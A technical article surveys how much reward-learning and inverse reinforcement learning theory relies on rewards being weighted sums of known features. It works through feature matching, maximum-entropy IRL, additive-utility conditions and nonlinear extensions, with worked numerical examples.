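# How much AI safety theory depends on rewards being linear in known features

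## What it means for a reward to be linear in known features

In reward learning, a machine learning system uses people's behaviour, comparisons or corrections to infer what they want, instead of using an objective that an engineer wrote by hand. This matters to AI safety because hand-written objectives tend to leave things out, and a capable system pursues the objective it has. The oldest branch is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns each state, action or answer a number for how good it is.

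Much of the theory, from the first IRL algorithms of 2000 to papers of late 2026, depends on the simplifying assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, action or answer, written as a number. The learner starts with the features and has to find only the weights.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list what a driver trades off on a highway: following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Both could drive, but neither believed he could write down the exact trade-off. Listing the features seems easier than setting their weights, so it is natural to let a machine learn the weights. This assumes that the list is right and that the reward is a weighted sum of its items, and either assumption can be wrong.

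### The setting and the formula

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment. In driving, for example, it could include the car's lane and the positions of nearby cars. An action is something the system can do in that state. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had five actions: steering into one of three lanes, or driving off the road on the left or the right. The current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

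The agent receives a reward at every step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as it would now, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards, and the value of a policy is its average return.

The linear assumption is then

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

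Here s is a state, φ(s) is the list of its k feature values, and w is a list of k weights, one for each feature. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. Features of a state and an action together, φ(s, a), work the same way.

The simulator had fifteen features. Five on-off features recorded where the car was (three lanes and two verges), and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane, with distance zero meaning a collision. A demonstrator drove for two minutes in each of several styles, and the algorithm looked for weights whose best policy matched the driving. For the "nice" style, it used a weight of −0.0767 on collisions, 0.0318 on the right lane and 0.0078 on the middle lane. A collision in the middle lane therefore scores 0.0078 − 0.0767 = −0.0689. For the "nasty" style, in which the demonstrator hit as many cars as possible, the weight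 on collisions was +0.2340. Both styles use the same features, so their rewards differ only in the weights w.

### Three claims in one formula

Writing R(s) = w·φ(s) for what a person really wants makes three claims at once, and they can fail separately.

- The reward is *linear*: each feature contributes in proportion to its value, and its contribution does not depend on the other features.
- The features are *known*: the learner can compute φ(s) for any state before it has seen any human behaviour.
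- The list is *complete*: it leaves out nothing that the true reward depends on.

Comparing states with identical feature values separates the first claim from the third. If the true reward differs between two such states, the list of features is incomplete, and no function of those features can equal the reward. For example, a pedestrian standing on the verge changes none of the simulator's fifteen numbers, so no function of those numbers can represent the reward of a driver who cares about pedestrians. If the true reward never differs between such states, it is some function of the features, and the only open question is the function's shape.

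Abbeel and Ng allow for rewards that are not linear in the known features by writing the true reward as w·φ(s) + ε(s), where the residual ε(s) is the part that no weighted sum of the given features reproduces. The residual can arise because the reward combines the features nonlinearly or because it depends on features missing from the list, and we cannot tell from its size whether to change the formula or add features.

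Researchers still routinely assume that rewards are linear in known features. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) starts from a finite decision process with a reward linear in a feature map. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) makes the same assumption, which it calls "widely used", for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system against a model of people's judgments. It fixes a mapping from each prompt and answer to d numbers, and supposes that some true weight vector on those numbers reproduces the real reward exactly.

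"Known" has a looser meaning now than it did in 2004. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on how a robot should question people about their preferences, assumes that a set of candidate features is available. These may come from an engineer, from training, or from a language model given a description of the task. They are known in the sense that the robot can compute them, but people may not be able to say what they measure.

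Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, give a procedure for building the list of features. The designer writes down every objective of the task and asks why each one matters, repeating the question until only fundamental objectives are left. "Avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" both reduce to minimising cost, measured as the price of the trip in dollars. "Drive smoothly" reduces to minimising passenger discomfort, for which they propose a satisfaction score. The procedure still relies on the completeness claim, but makes it explicit by assuming that each fundamental objective has some set of measurable variables that captures it. Where no such set exists, they suggest redefining the objective or splitting it into more concrete parts.

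### When the assumption has no content

On a finite set of states, every reward is linear in some list of features. For states s₁ to s_n, we can define an indicator feature φᵢ that equals 1 in state sᵢ and 0 everywhere else, and give it the weight wᵢ = R(sᵢ). Exactly one feature is nonzero in each state, and its weight is the reward there, so the weighted sum equals R for any R. Abbeel and Ng make the same point with a separate feature for each state-action pair.

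Saying that a reward is linear in features rules nothing out unless the features are few and fixed in advance. With n states, the possible rewards fill an n-dimensional space, and k features span at most a k-dimensional subspace of it. Abbeel and Ng's other experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where indicators for single cells would need 16,384 weights. They used 64 features instead, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells, which assumes that all 256 cells in a block have the same reward. The assumption was correct in their grid because they generated the true rewards that way.

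Having few features also makes learning possible. With a separate indicator feature for each state, learning the reward of one state gives no information about the others, and an infinite set of states would need an infinite table. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used a table of rewards for finite state spaces and a linear approximation for large or infinite ones.

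A second kind of linearity is easy to confuse with the assumption, and it comes free. For a policy π, let d(s) be the discounted number of visits to state s, that is, the sum over all times t of γ^t times the probability of being in s at time t. Then

E[Σₜ γ^t R(sₜ)] = Σₜ γ^t Σₛ Pr(sₜ = s) R(s) = Σₛ d(s) R(s).

The first step writes out the average at each time, and the second collects the terms that belong to the same state. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) likewise describes value as visits multiplied by reward. The derivation holds for any R, so the expected return is linear in the visits even when R is a highly nonlinear function of the car's speed and position.

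With γ = 0.9 and the lane weights above, a car that stays in the right lane forever makes 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 discounted visits to it and earns 0.318 from its lane. A car that starts there and alternates with the middle lane makes about 5.26 discounted visits to the right lane and 4.74 to the middle, and earns about 0.204. The derivation requires the return to be a sum of rewards for single moments. A preference for passing through a town exactly once can't be written as such a sum unless the state also records where the car has been.

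The linear assumption enters only at the next step. Substituting w·φ(s) for R(s) gives a value of w·μ, where μ = Σₛ d(s)φ(s) is the list of feature expectations, the policy's expected discounted total of each feature. Early IRL algorithms take μ as their target. Even if a policy visits thousands of states, the k numbers in μ are enough to calculate its value for any w. Without the linear assumption, that calculation needs the whole table of visits, d(s).

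### A reward that is not a sum

Suppose an AI system's answer earns a reward of 1 if it is both helpful and safe, and 0 otherwise. Let a be 1 for a helpful answer and 0 for an unhelpful one, and let b do the same for safety. Both features are known, and the reward depends on nothing else. But the reward is the product ab, and no weighted sum of a and b equals it, even with a constant added.

How close can a sum come? Multiplying out (a − ½)(b − ½) and rearranging gives

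ab = −1/4 + a/2 + b/2 + (a − ½)(b − ½).

If the four combinations are equally likely, the last term averages zero and is uncorrelated with a and b, so the rest of the right-hand side is the least-squares linear fit.

| Helpful (a) | Safe (b) | True reward | Best linear fit | Fit minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | −1/4 |

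The fit is off by 1/4 in every case, and no other weights give a smaller worst error. For any weighted sum, the scores of "both" and "neither" add up to the same total as the scores of "helpful only" and "safe only". The true totals are 1 and 0, so the four errors must add up to at least 1 in size, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more.

The fit ranks the right answer first, but its scores for lower-ranked answers are wrong. The true reward is zero for every unsafe answer, while the fit gives an extra half point when an unsafe answer is more helpful. It would therefore reward more helpful instructions for a weapon, which it should not do.

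OpenAI used a reward of this shape in the safety training of GPT-5 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). One model scores an answer's helpfulness h from 0 to 1, another scores its safety s from 0 to 1, and the reward is h·s. A severe violation has s = 0, which makes the reward zero however helpful the answer is, whereas an average of the two scores could still be as high as one half. Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative, so a model can still earn a high reward when it has to decline.

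The reward becomes exactly linear if the designer adds a third feature equal to ab, gives it weight 1, and gives a and b weight 0. Any reward on n yes-or-no features can likewise be written as a weighted sum of the products of all possible subsets of those features, counting the empty subset as a constant. There are 2ⁿ such products, as many as there are combinations of values, so using them all is equivalent to using the table of indicators. For twenty features, that means 1,048,576 weights.

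Adding features can thus always make a nonlinear reward linear, and Shi and Knox, following Ng and Russell, defend linear rewards partly on that ground. But this makes it harder to assume that the features are known. A designer who adds only the product of helpfulness and safety must already know that the two interact, which is a fact about what people want, and the learner was meant to discover such facts.

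### When preferences justify a sum

Decision analysts faced the same problem decades earlier, when they scored cars, airport sites and medical treatments on several attributes. They worked out which preferences allow an additive score, V(x) = v₁(x₁) + … + v_n(x_n). The conditions depend on whether the choices involve risk, and Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) covers both cases.

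For choices without risk, the central condition is mutual preferential independence. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, calls a group of attributes preferentially independent if a person's ranking of outcomes that differ only in that group stays the same whatever values the other attributes take. The independence is mutual if this holds for every group. Debreu (1960), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved that mutual preferential independence guarantees an additive score when preferences are continuous and at least three attributes matter.

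With two attributes, passing the independence test does not guarantee that a score can be made additive, as Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) explain in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*. The score x + y + min(x, y) passes the test because it rises with both x and y. It rates (1, 1) equal to (0, 3), and (0, 4) equal to (2, 1). Under any additive score, adding those two equalities and cancelling the shared terms would make (1, 4) equal to (2, 3). The original score gives them 6 and 7, so it violates this requirement, which is called the Thomsen condition.

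Even a simple preference about dinner can violate preferential independence. *CP-nets* (2004), a paper on networks that represent conditional preferences, describes a diner who prefers red wine with vegetable soup and white wine with fish soup. If a score adds points for the soup to points for the wine, the soup's points cancel when we compare two wines served with the same soup. Red would then have to score both higher and lower than white, which is impossible. Adding a feature for whether the wine suits the soup would let an additive score represent these preferences.

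Even where an additive score exists, it need not be linear in the attributes as measured. Each vᵢ can be a curve. For example, ten extra minutes may matter more on a short trip than on a long one. To write the score as w·φ, the designer has to know the shape of each curve and build it into the feature. A correct ranking also doesn't show that the sizes of the score differences mean anything. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) criticizes published work that defends additive value functions by citing mutual preferential independence without mentioning the further assumptions about strength of preference.

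For choices between gambles, an additive utility requires a stronger condition called additive independence. A person must be indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute, taken by itself, the same probabilities. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (Fishburn, 1965) defines independence in terms of indifference between certain pairs of gambles and shows that an additive utility follows.

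*Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) describes a person who assigns utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. One gamble makes all four outcomes equally likely, and another gives an even chance of both or neither. Each gamble gives a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth, but their expected utilities are 2 and 5/2. The person prefers the second gamble because health and wealth are worth more to them together, and an additive utility can't represent that preference. An additive score can still rank the outcomes correctly when they are certain, since two points for health and one for wealth give scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

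The same gap exists for products like h·s. As long as neither score is zero, the logarithm of the product is the sum log h + log s, which ranks individual answers exactly as the product does but can rank systems differently on average. Suppose one system gives answers that score 1 on both counts half the time and 0.1 on both the other half. A second system's answers always score 1 on one count and 0.1 on the other, and each count gets the 1 half the time. The first system has the higher average product, 0.505 compared with 0.1, but the two systems have the same average logarithmic sum.

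Reinforcement learning involves choosing between gambles, because a policy yields a probability distribution over outcomes and the learner maximises an average. The value w·μ depends only on the average amount of each feature, not on which features occur together. Suppose a is 1 when an answer is helpful and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 when it is safe and 0 otherwise. One system's answers are both helpful and safe half the time and neither the other half. Another system's answers are helpful but unsafe half the time and safe but unhelpful the other half. Any weighted sum of a and b gives the two systems the same average score, although under the true reward ab the first averages 1/2 and the second averages 0.

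Shi and Knox still choose a linear reward because it is computationally feasible, easy to interpret and suited to their way of learning the weights. A person who prefers trip A to trip B reveals that w·(x(A) − x(B)) is at least zero, where w is the list of weights and x lists a trip's features. This rules out all weights on one side of a flat plane. Well-chosen questions keep shrinking the remaining region, and the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Their other reason, taken from Ng and Russell, is that linear rewards are "generally sufficient". Only this reason is about what people want, and the additive-independence test could check whether it holds for a given list of features, one pair of gambles at a time.

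## The first guarantees, 2000 to 2008

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell made this precise in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by characterising every reward function under which a given policy is optimal.

Take a finite set of states and a reward that depends only on the state. An action can't change the reward of the state the agent is already in, so it matters only through the states that follow. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the resulting condition in a lecture on the paper. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every action a,

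Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and V(s′) is the average return from s′ onwards under π. The states that follow the policy's own action must be, on average, at least as valuable as those that follow any other action. Since V is a sum of visits multiplied by rewards, each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

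Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move between two rooms, A and B, and it always goes to B and stays there. The inequalities reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A), which holds if the reward is much higher in B, slightly higher in B, or zero in both rooms. In any environment, a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so no demonstration can rule it out.

Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among the candidate rewards. They preferred rewards under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin. They also penalised the sum of the absolute rewards, which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states. Linear programming can solve the resulting problem efficiently, but the rules are based on the researchers' preferences about rewards, not on evidence about the demonstrator.

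None of this requires features. For large state spaces, Ng and Russell used a weighted sum of features as the reward, so the value of a policy is w₁V₁ + … + w_kV_k, where Vᵢ is what the value would be if feature i were the whole reward. The same inequalities then constrain k weights instead of one reward per state. But if there are too few features, the only weights that satisfy every inequality may be trivial ones, such as all zeros.

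### Matching features without finding the weights

Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by no longer trying to recover the reward. They asked only for a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator, and under the linear assumption a policy's expected return is w·μ(π), where μ(π) is its list of feature expectations. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's list, and suppose the learner finds a policy π whose list lies within a distance τ of it. Then for any weights w of length at most 1,

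|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ τ.

The double bars mean straight-line length. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Abbeel and Ng scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. These conditions keep the length of w at or below 1 and every reward between −1 and 1.

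The proof uses only the length of the true weights. A learner that matches the features therefore matches the return under all allowed weights, including the true ones, without having to identify them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, still presents feature matching as the practical way around reward ambiguity.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng gave an algorithm called the max-margin method:

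1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most τ, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the same optimisation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two groups of points. When the algorithm stops, for every allowed w, some policy on the list comes within τ of the demonstrator. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the learner can mix them by picking one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. Some mixture of at most k + 1 policies comes within τ of μ_E.

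Their projection method replaces step 2 with a simple geometric calculation. It tracks the feature expectations of the current mixture as a point and uses the vector from that point to μ_E as the next weights. After computing the best policy for those weights, it moves the point along the line towards the new policy's feature expectations, stopping where it is closest to μ_E.

Suppose the features record the share of time a car spends in the right lane and in the middle lane, and the demonstrator's shares are 0.6 and 0.4. The learner can stay right (1, 0), stay in the middle (0, 1) or stay left (0, 0). Starting from the left lane, the method uses the weights (0.6, 0.4), (0, 0.4), (0.18, 0.11) and (0.08, 0.16), while the remaining distance falls from 0.72 to 0.40, 0.21 and 0.17. The larger weight is on the right lane first, then the middle, and continues to alternate. Each set of weights only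 gives the direction in which the current mixture still falls short, so the later sets are not better estimates of what the demonstrator wants.

### How much data and computation it takes

Abbeel and Ng proved that both methods stop after a number of iterations of order

k/((1 − γ)²τ²) · log(k/((1 − γ)τ)).

The proof shows that each iteration shrinks the distance to μ_E by at least a fixed factor for as long as the distance exceeds τ. The learner also has to estimate μ_E from demonstrations. To come within τ of the demonstrator's return with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

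m ≥ 2k/(τ(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations. This follows from bounding the sampling error of each feature's average separately and then combining the k errors.

Using a short list of features keeps the number of states out of both formulas, but the constants are large. With 64 features, a permitted loss of a tenth of the largest possible return and δ = 0.05, the second formula requires about 100,000 demonstrations.

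In practice the method needed far fewer demonstrations. The test grid had 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions that each had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. The method came close to the demonstrator's return after only a few demonstrations. A baseline that copied the demonstrator's action in every cell seen before, and acted at random elsewhere, needed many more. Two other baselines, which used one rule for choosing actions throughout each region, never reached the demonstrator's level. The method needed even fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions carried rewards, but not how large the rewards were.

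The driving experiment had no true reward to score against, so the evidence is how closely the learned driving resembled the demonstrations. The demonstrator drove in five styles for two minutes each, giving 1,200 samples per style. The researchers ran the algorithm for 30 iterations and then chose a policy by inspection. The table shows the share of time the demonstrator and the learner spent in collisions and in the right lane, with the demonstrator's figure first.

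| Style | In collision | In right lane | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0% / 0.0% | 59.8% / 60.4% | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | 11.7% / 13.3% | 47.0% / 57.6% | +0.2340 |
| Right lane, avoiding cars | 0.0% / 0.0% | 70.6% / 74.5% | −0.1056 |
| Right verge, returning to hit cars | 6.0% / 5.7% | 29.1% / 26.7% | +0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring cars | 6.0% / 5.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | +0.0094 |

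Abbeel and Ng published figures for six features, which were collisions and the five positions across the road. For the nice style, the demonstrator's and the learner's figures are 0.051 apart in straight-line distance. By the proof above, the two drivers' average rewards per step can differ by at most that much under any weights of length 1 on those six features. For the nasty style the distance is 0.19, mainly because the learner spent 32% of its time in the middle lane and the demonstrator 47%, a difference that someone who cared about lanes could notice.

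### When the reward is only nearly linear

Abbeel and Ng remark that performance degrades gracefully when the true reward includes a residual ε(s), with a loss proportional to its largest size. They give no constant, but it is easy to work out. Let d_E(s) and d(s) be the discounted visits of the demonstrator and the learner to state s. The demonstrator's return minus the learner's is

w·(μ_E − μ(π)) + Σₛ (d_E(s) − d(s)) ε(s).

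Feature matching keeps the first term below τ. For the second, suppose the residual is always between −ε and ε. Each policy makes 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits, so its residuals sum to between −ε/(1 − γ) and ε/(1 − γ). The two policies' totals can therefore differ by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this permits a loss of 10 when the largest possible return is 100. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) includes the same term in its guarantee, and no number of demonstrations removes it.

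A learner can lose that much. Suppose a car has two features, a constant 1 and its speed v, scaled from 0 to 1. The demonstrator always drives at half speed, and the true reward is 1 − 2|v − ½|, which is 1 at half speed and 0 when the car is parked or at full speed. The closest weighted sum of the features is the constant ½, which is off by ½ at all three speeds. The learner flips a coin before each trip, staying parked on heads and driving at full speed on tails. Its average speed is ½, so both features match the demonstrator's on average. But it earns 0 at every step while the demonstrator earns 1, so the total loss is 1/(1 − γ), which equals the formula's bound for a residual of ½.

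The feature-matching algorithms could easily return this mixture. Every policy they compute after the initial one is optimal for some weighted sum of the features, and whenever speed has a nonzero weight, the optimal car is either parked or at full speed. A steady driver and an erratic one with the same average speed have the same feature expectations, so the algorithms can't distinguish them.

Part of this problem remains even when the reward is known exactly. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, point out that an imitator that takes each action in each state as often as the expert does will earn the same average return, but its returns can be more spread out, so a reckless imitator can match a cautious expert's average.

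The bound depends on the worst state, so one omission can make it useless. Suppose the features describe a driver's reward perfectly except in one state, where the car hits a pedestrian. The true reward there is −1, but the state has the same features as an ordinary stretch of road with reward 0. With weights that fit every other state, the largest residual is 1, and for γ = 0.99 the bound on the loss is 200. Returns range from −100 to 100, so no policy could lose more than that anyway.

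The state is rare in the demonstrations because the demonstrator deliberately avoids it, but feature matching gives the learner no reason to do the same, so this rarity doesn't bound the learner's loss. If the learner happens to avoid the state too, the actual loss is small, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this. A useful bound would need some limit on how often the learner visits states where the features are wrong. Later researchers derived other bounds for a learner that sees only some of the features.

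### Beating the demonstrator

Feature matching keeps the learner from doing much worse than the demonstrator, but also from doing much better, so if the demonstrator drives badly, the learner does too. Syed and Schapire removed the upper limit by assuming that the designer knows the sign of every weight. They defined each feature so that more of it is never worse, which makes all the weights nonnegative, and scaled the weights to add up to 1.

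They then treat learning as a game. The apprentice chooses a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent who wants the apprentice to look bad chooses the weights. The value of the game is

v* = max over ψ, min over w, of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent chooses first. Once the weights are fixed, an optimal policy for them does at least as well as the demonstrator, so v* can't be negative. It is positive whenever some mixture collects more of every feature than the demonstrator does.

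The algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and computes the best policy for those weights. It then lowers the weights most on the features where that policy did best relative to the demonstrator, so the features where it lags count for more. It repeats these steps and outputs an equal mixture of all the policies it found. The number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of k, whereas the bound for the projection method grows as k log k.

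Syed and Schapire tested it in a driving simulator with three features: avoiding collisions, staying on the road and speed. One demonstrator drove as fast as possible and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection method reproduced that rate, while the new algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection method copied this too, while the new algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions or off-road events.

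This improvement depends on the features more than imitation does. The algorithm treats slow driving as a fault because speed is listed as good. If a demonstrator drives slowly because of a school that no feature records, the algorithm will still speed up wherever it can without colliding. It can't distinguish a demonstrator's mistake from a consideration missing from the list. When designers are unsure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. If designers do this for every feature, v* becomes zero and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

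### A probability for every path

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity in a different way. Many mixtures of policies match the same feature expectations, and some of them favour particular paths for no reason that the data supply. Ziebart and his colleagues chose the probability distribution over paths that matches the demonstrated features and otherwise has the greatest entropy, which means that it is as noncommittal as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

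P(path) = exp(w·φ(path)) / Z,

where φ(path) adds up the features along the path and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. For random outcomes they used an approximation.

The exponent is a weighted sum of these features because the model has to match only their averages. The learner fits the weights by repeatedly moving them in the direction of the demonstrated feature counts minus the model's expected counts. At the best fit this difference is zero, so the feature counts match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. A zero reward also no longer explains all behavior, because it makes every path equally likely, and someone driving to an airport favors some paths over others.

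They applied the model to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The states were the road network's more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features counted the miles driven on each category of road and the turns of each type. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, and the overlap was at least 90% in 53.0% of trips. The same two figures were 72.4% and 43.1% for predicting the fastest route from road speeds, and 75.3% and 46.6% for a max-margin method with learned weights.

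This is better evidence for linear rewards than the grid was, since nobody had constructed the drivers' preferences as a weighted sum. But it is only evidence about how well such rewards predict routes. Ziebart and his colleagues supposed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, and none of these is among the 22 features, which describe roads and turns. Although the records covered all hours of the day, no feature represents traffic. The model treats departures from the best route as random, so it does not distinguish a driver who avoids a congested bridge from one who makes a mistake.

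### What current theory uses the assumption for

Later methods replace the weighted sum with nonlinear functions, but theorists continue to use it because it makes certain proofs possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a descendant of the maximum-entropy method that fits weights by minimising

J*(w) − w·μ_E.

J*(w) is the best achievable return under w, plus a bonus for randomness, and the learner replaces μ_E with an average over n demonstrations. The data therefore enter only through a term linear in w, so sampling noise can change the slope of the function being minimised but not its curvature. From this, they prove that the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, while earlier bounds on the imitation error fell only as 1/√n. With a hundred times as many demonstrations, the bound shrinks by a factor of a hundred instead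 of ten.

The result also covers demonstrators whose behaviour no reward in the linear class explains. The learner then converges to the best available linear reward, but the behaviour it produces still differs from the demonstrator's, however much data the learner gets. The features can be hand-designed or come from a pretrained network, but the proof assumes they are fixed.

Linearity can also make optimisation easier. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) infer rewards in large populations of interacting agents. When the reward is linear in a finite list of features, the problem is convex and gradient descent can solve it. For a much richer class of rewards, they needed a separate formulation and a separate convergence argument.

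*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses the assumption that rewards are linear in known features to compare different kinds of feedback. If a person never makes mistakes, then a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or an emergency stop each shows that one path is at least as good as another. Under a linear reward, each therefore rules out the weights on one side of a plane, and the volume of the remaining weights measures the ambiguity. In the researchers' example, five demonstrations reduced this volume more than five pieces of any other feedback, because each demonstration shows that one path is at least as good as many others. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the least ambiguity, but even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several rewards possible.

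That leftover ambiguity matters when the learner has to act in a new environment. Matching features is enough where the demonstrator acted, but a robot facing different friction or a different floor plan has no demonstration to match and needs the reward itself. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. Because the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the learner can construct an ellipsoid of plausible weights and pick the environment that would be most informative about its widest directions. After a warm-up period, their bound on the loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The bound depends on how many directions in weight space the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments.

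With 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up performed as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. It often chose mazes whose goals were all unreachable. A demonstrator who wanders evenly around such a maze shows that all the reachable cells are equally good. The features in these experiments were separate indicators for states and actions, so the results don't test whether a short list of meaningful features would fit. Villin and his colleagues name linear rewards as a limitation, and suggest training a neural network and using its last hidden layer as φ.

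## Nonlinear and learned rewards in inverse reinforcement learning, 2007 to 2026

Learning the features from data, as Villin and his colleagues suggest, is almost as old an idea as feature matching. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2007), started from an algorithm that looks for weights under which the demonstrated path beats every other path by a margin. They called its weighted sum of fixed features "arguably the most restrictive assumption" of the approach, and added a loop that creates new features:

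1. Fit weights to the current features and plan the best path under them.
2. Collect the feature values along that path and along the demonstrated one.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.
4. Run the classifier on every cell of every map, add its output to the list as a new feature, and return to step 1.

The reward is still a weighted sum, but the designer no longer supplies all the features. In one test, the supplied features were an overhead photograph, five blurred copies of it and a constant. The linear version could find nothing better than a nearly uniform cost, so it planned straight lines. The first feature that boosting added was largely a road detector. On an off-road robot, a few rounds of boosting on 301 examples gave a lower error than a cost system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing.

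Boosting works less well when most of the given features are irrelevant. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduces an algorithm that builds new features as logical combinations of the given ones, and compares it with boosting. In the comparison, the demonstrator drove fast on a simulated highway, but not in the right lane.

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Average speed |
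|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.0% | 2.410 |
| Feature construction | 22.9% | 2.314 |
| Boosting, starting from one relevant feature | 24.1% | 2.410 |
| Boosting | 27.2% | 1.068 |
| Linear maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 1.053 |

Boosting did no better than the linear method it was meant to improve. Levine and colleagues attribute this to its classifiers, which use only two paths, the demonstrated one and the current best one, while feature construction uses every state. Boosting from a single relevant speed feature reproduced the demonstrator's average speed to three decimal places, but the car sometimes sped in the right lane. The demonstrator's rule depends on both speed and lane, so it can't be inferred from average speed alone.

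### Nonlinear functions of given features

A year later the same three researchers stopped building features and let the reward be almost any smooth function of the ones they had. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. It favours rewards that are similar in states with similar features, and it measures the similarity of two feature lists x and x′ by

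k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

The number λᵢ sets how much feature i matters. If it is zero, states that differ only in that feature count as identical. The learner picks a set of reference states, estimates their rewards, and uses k to interpolate the rewards of all other states. It then calculates how probable the demonstrations would be under Ziebart and his colleagues' maximum-entropy model, and adjusts the estimates and the λᵢ to make the demonstrations probable while keeping the reward function simple.

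They tested it on Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects. Let a be 1 in cells within three steps of colour 1 and 0 elsewhere, and let b be 1 in cells within two steps of colour 2 and 0 elsewhere. The reward is positive where a and b are both 1, negative where only a is 1, and zero elsewhere. If the positive and negative rewards are +1 and −1, the reward equals 2ab − a. If the four combinations of a and b were equally common, the best linear fit would be b − ½, which ignores colour 1 and gives a cell near only colour 2 the same score as a cell near both colours.

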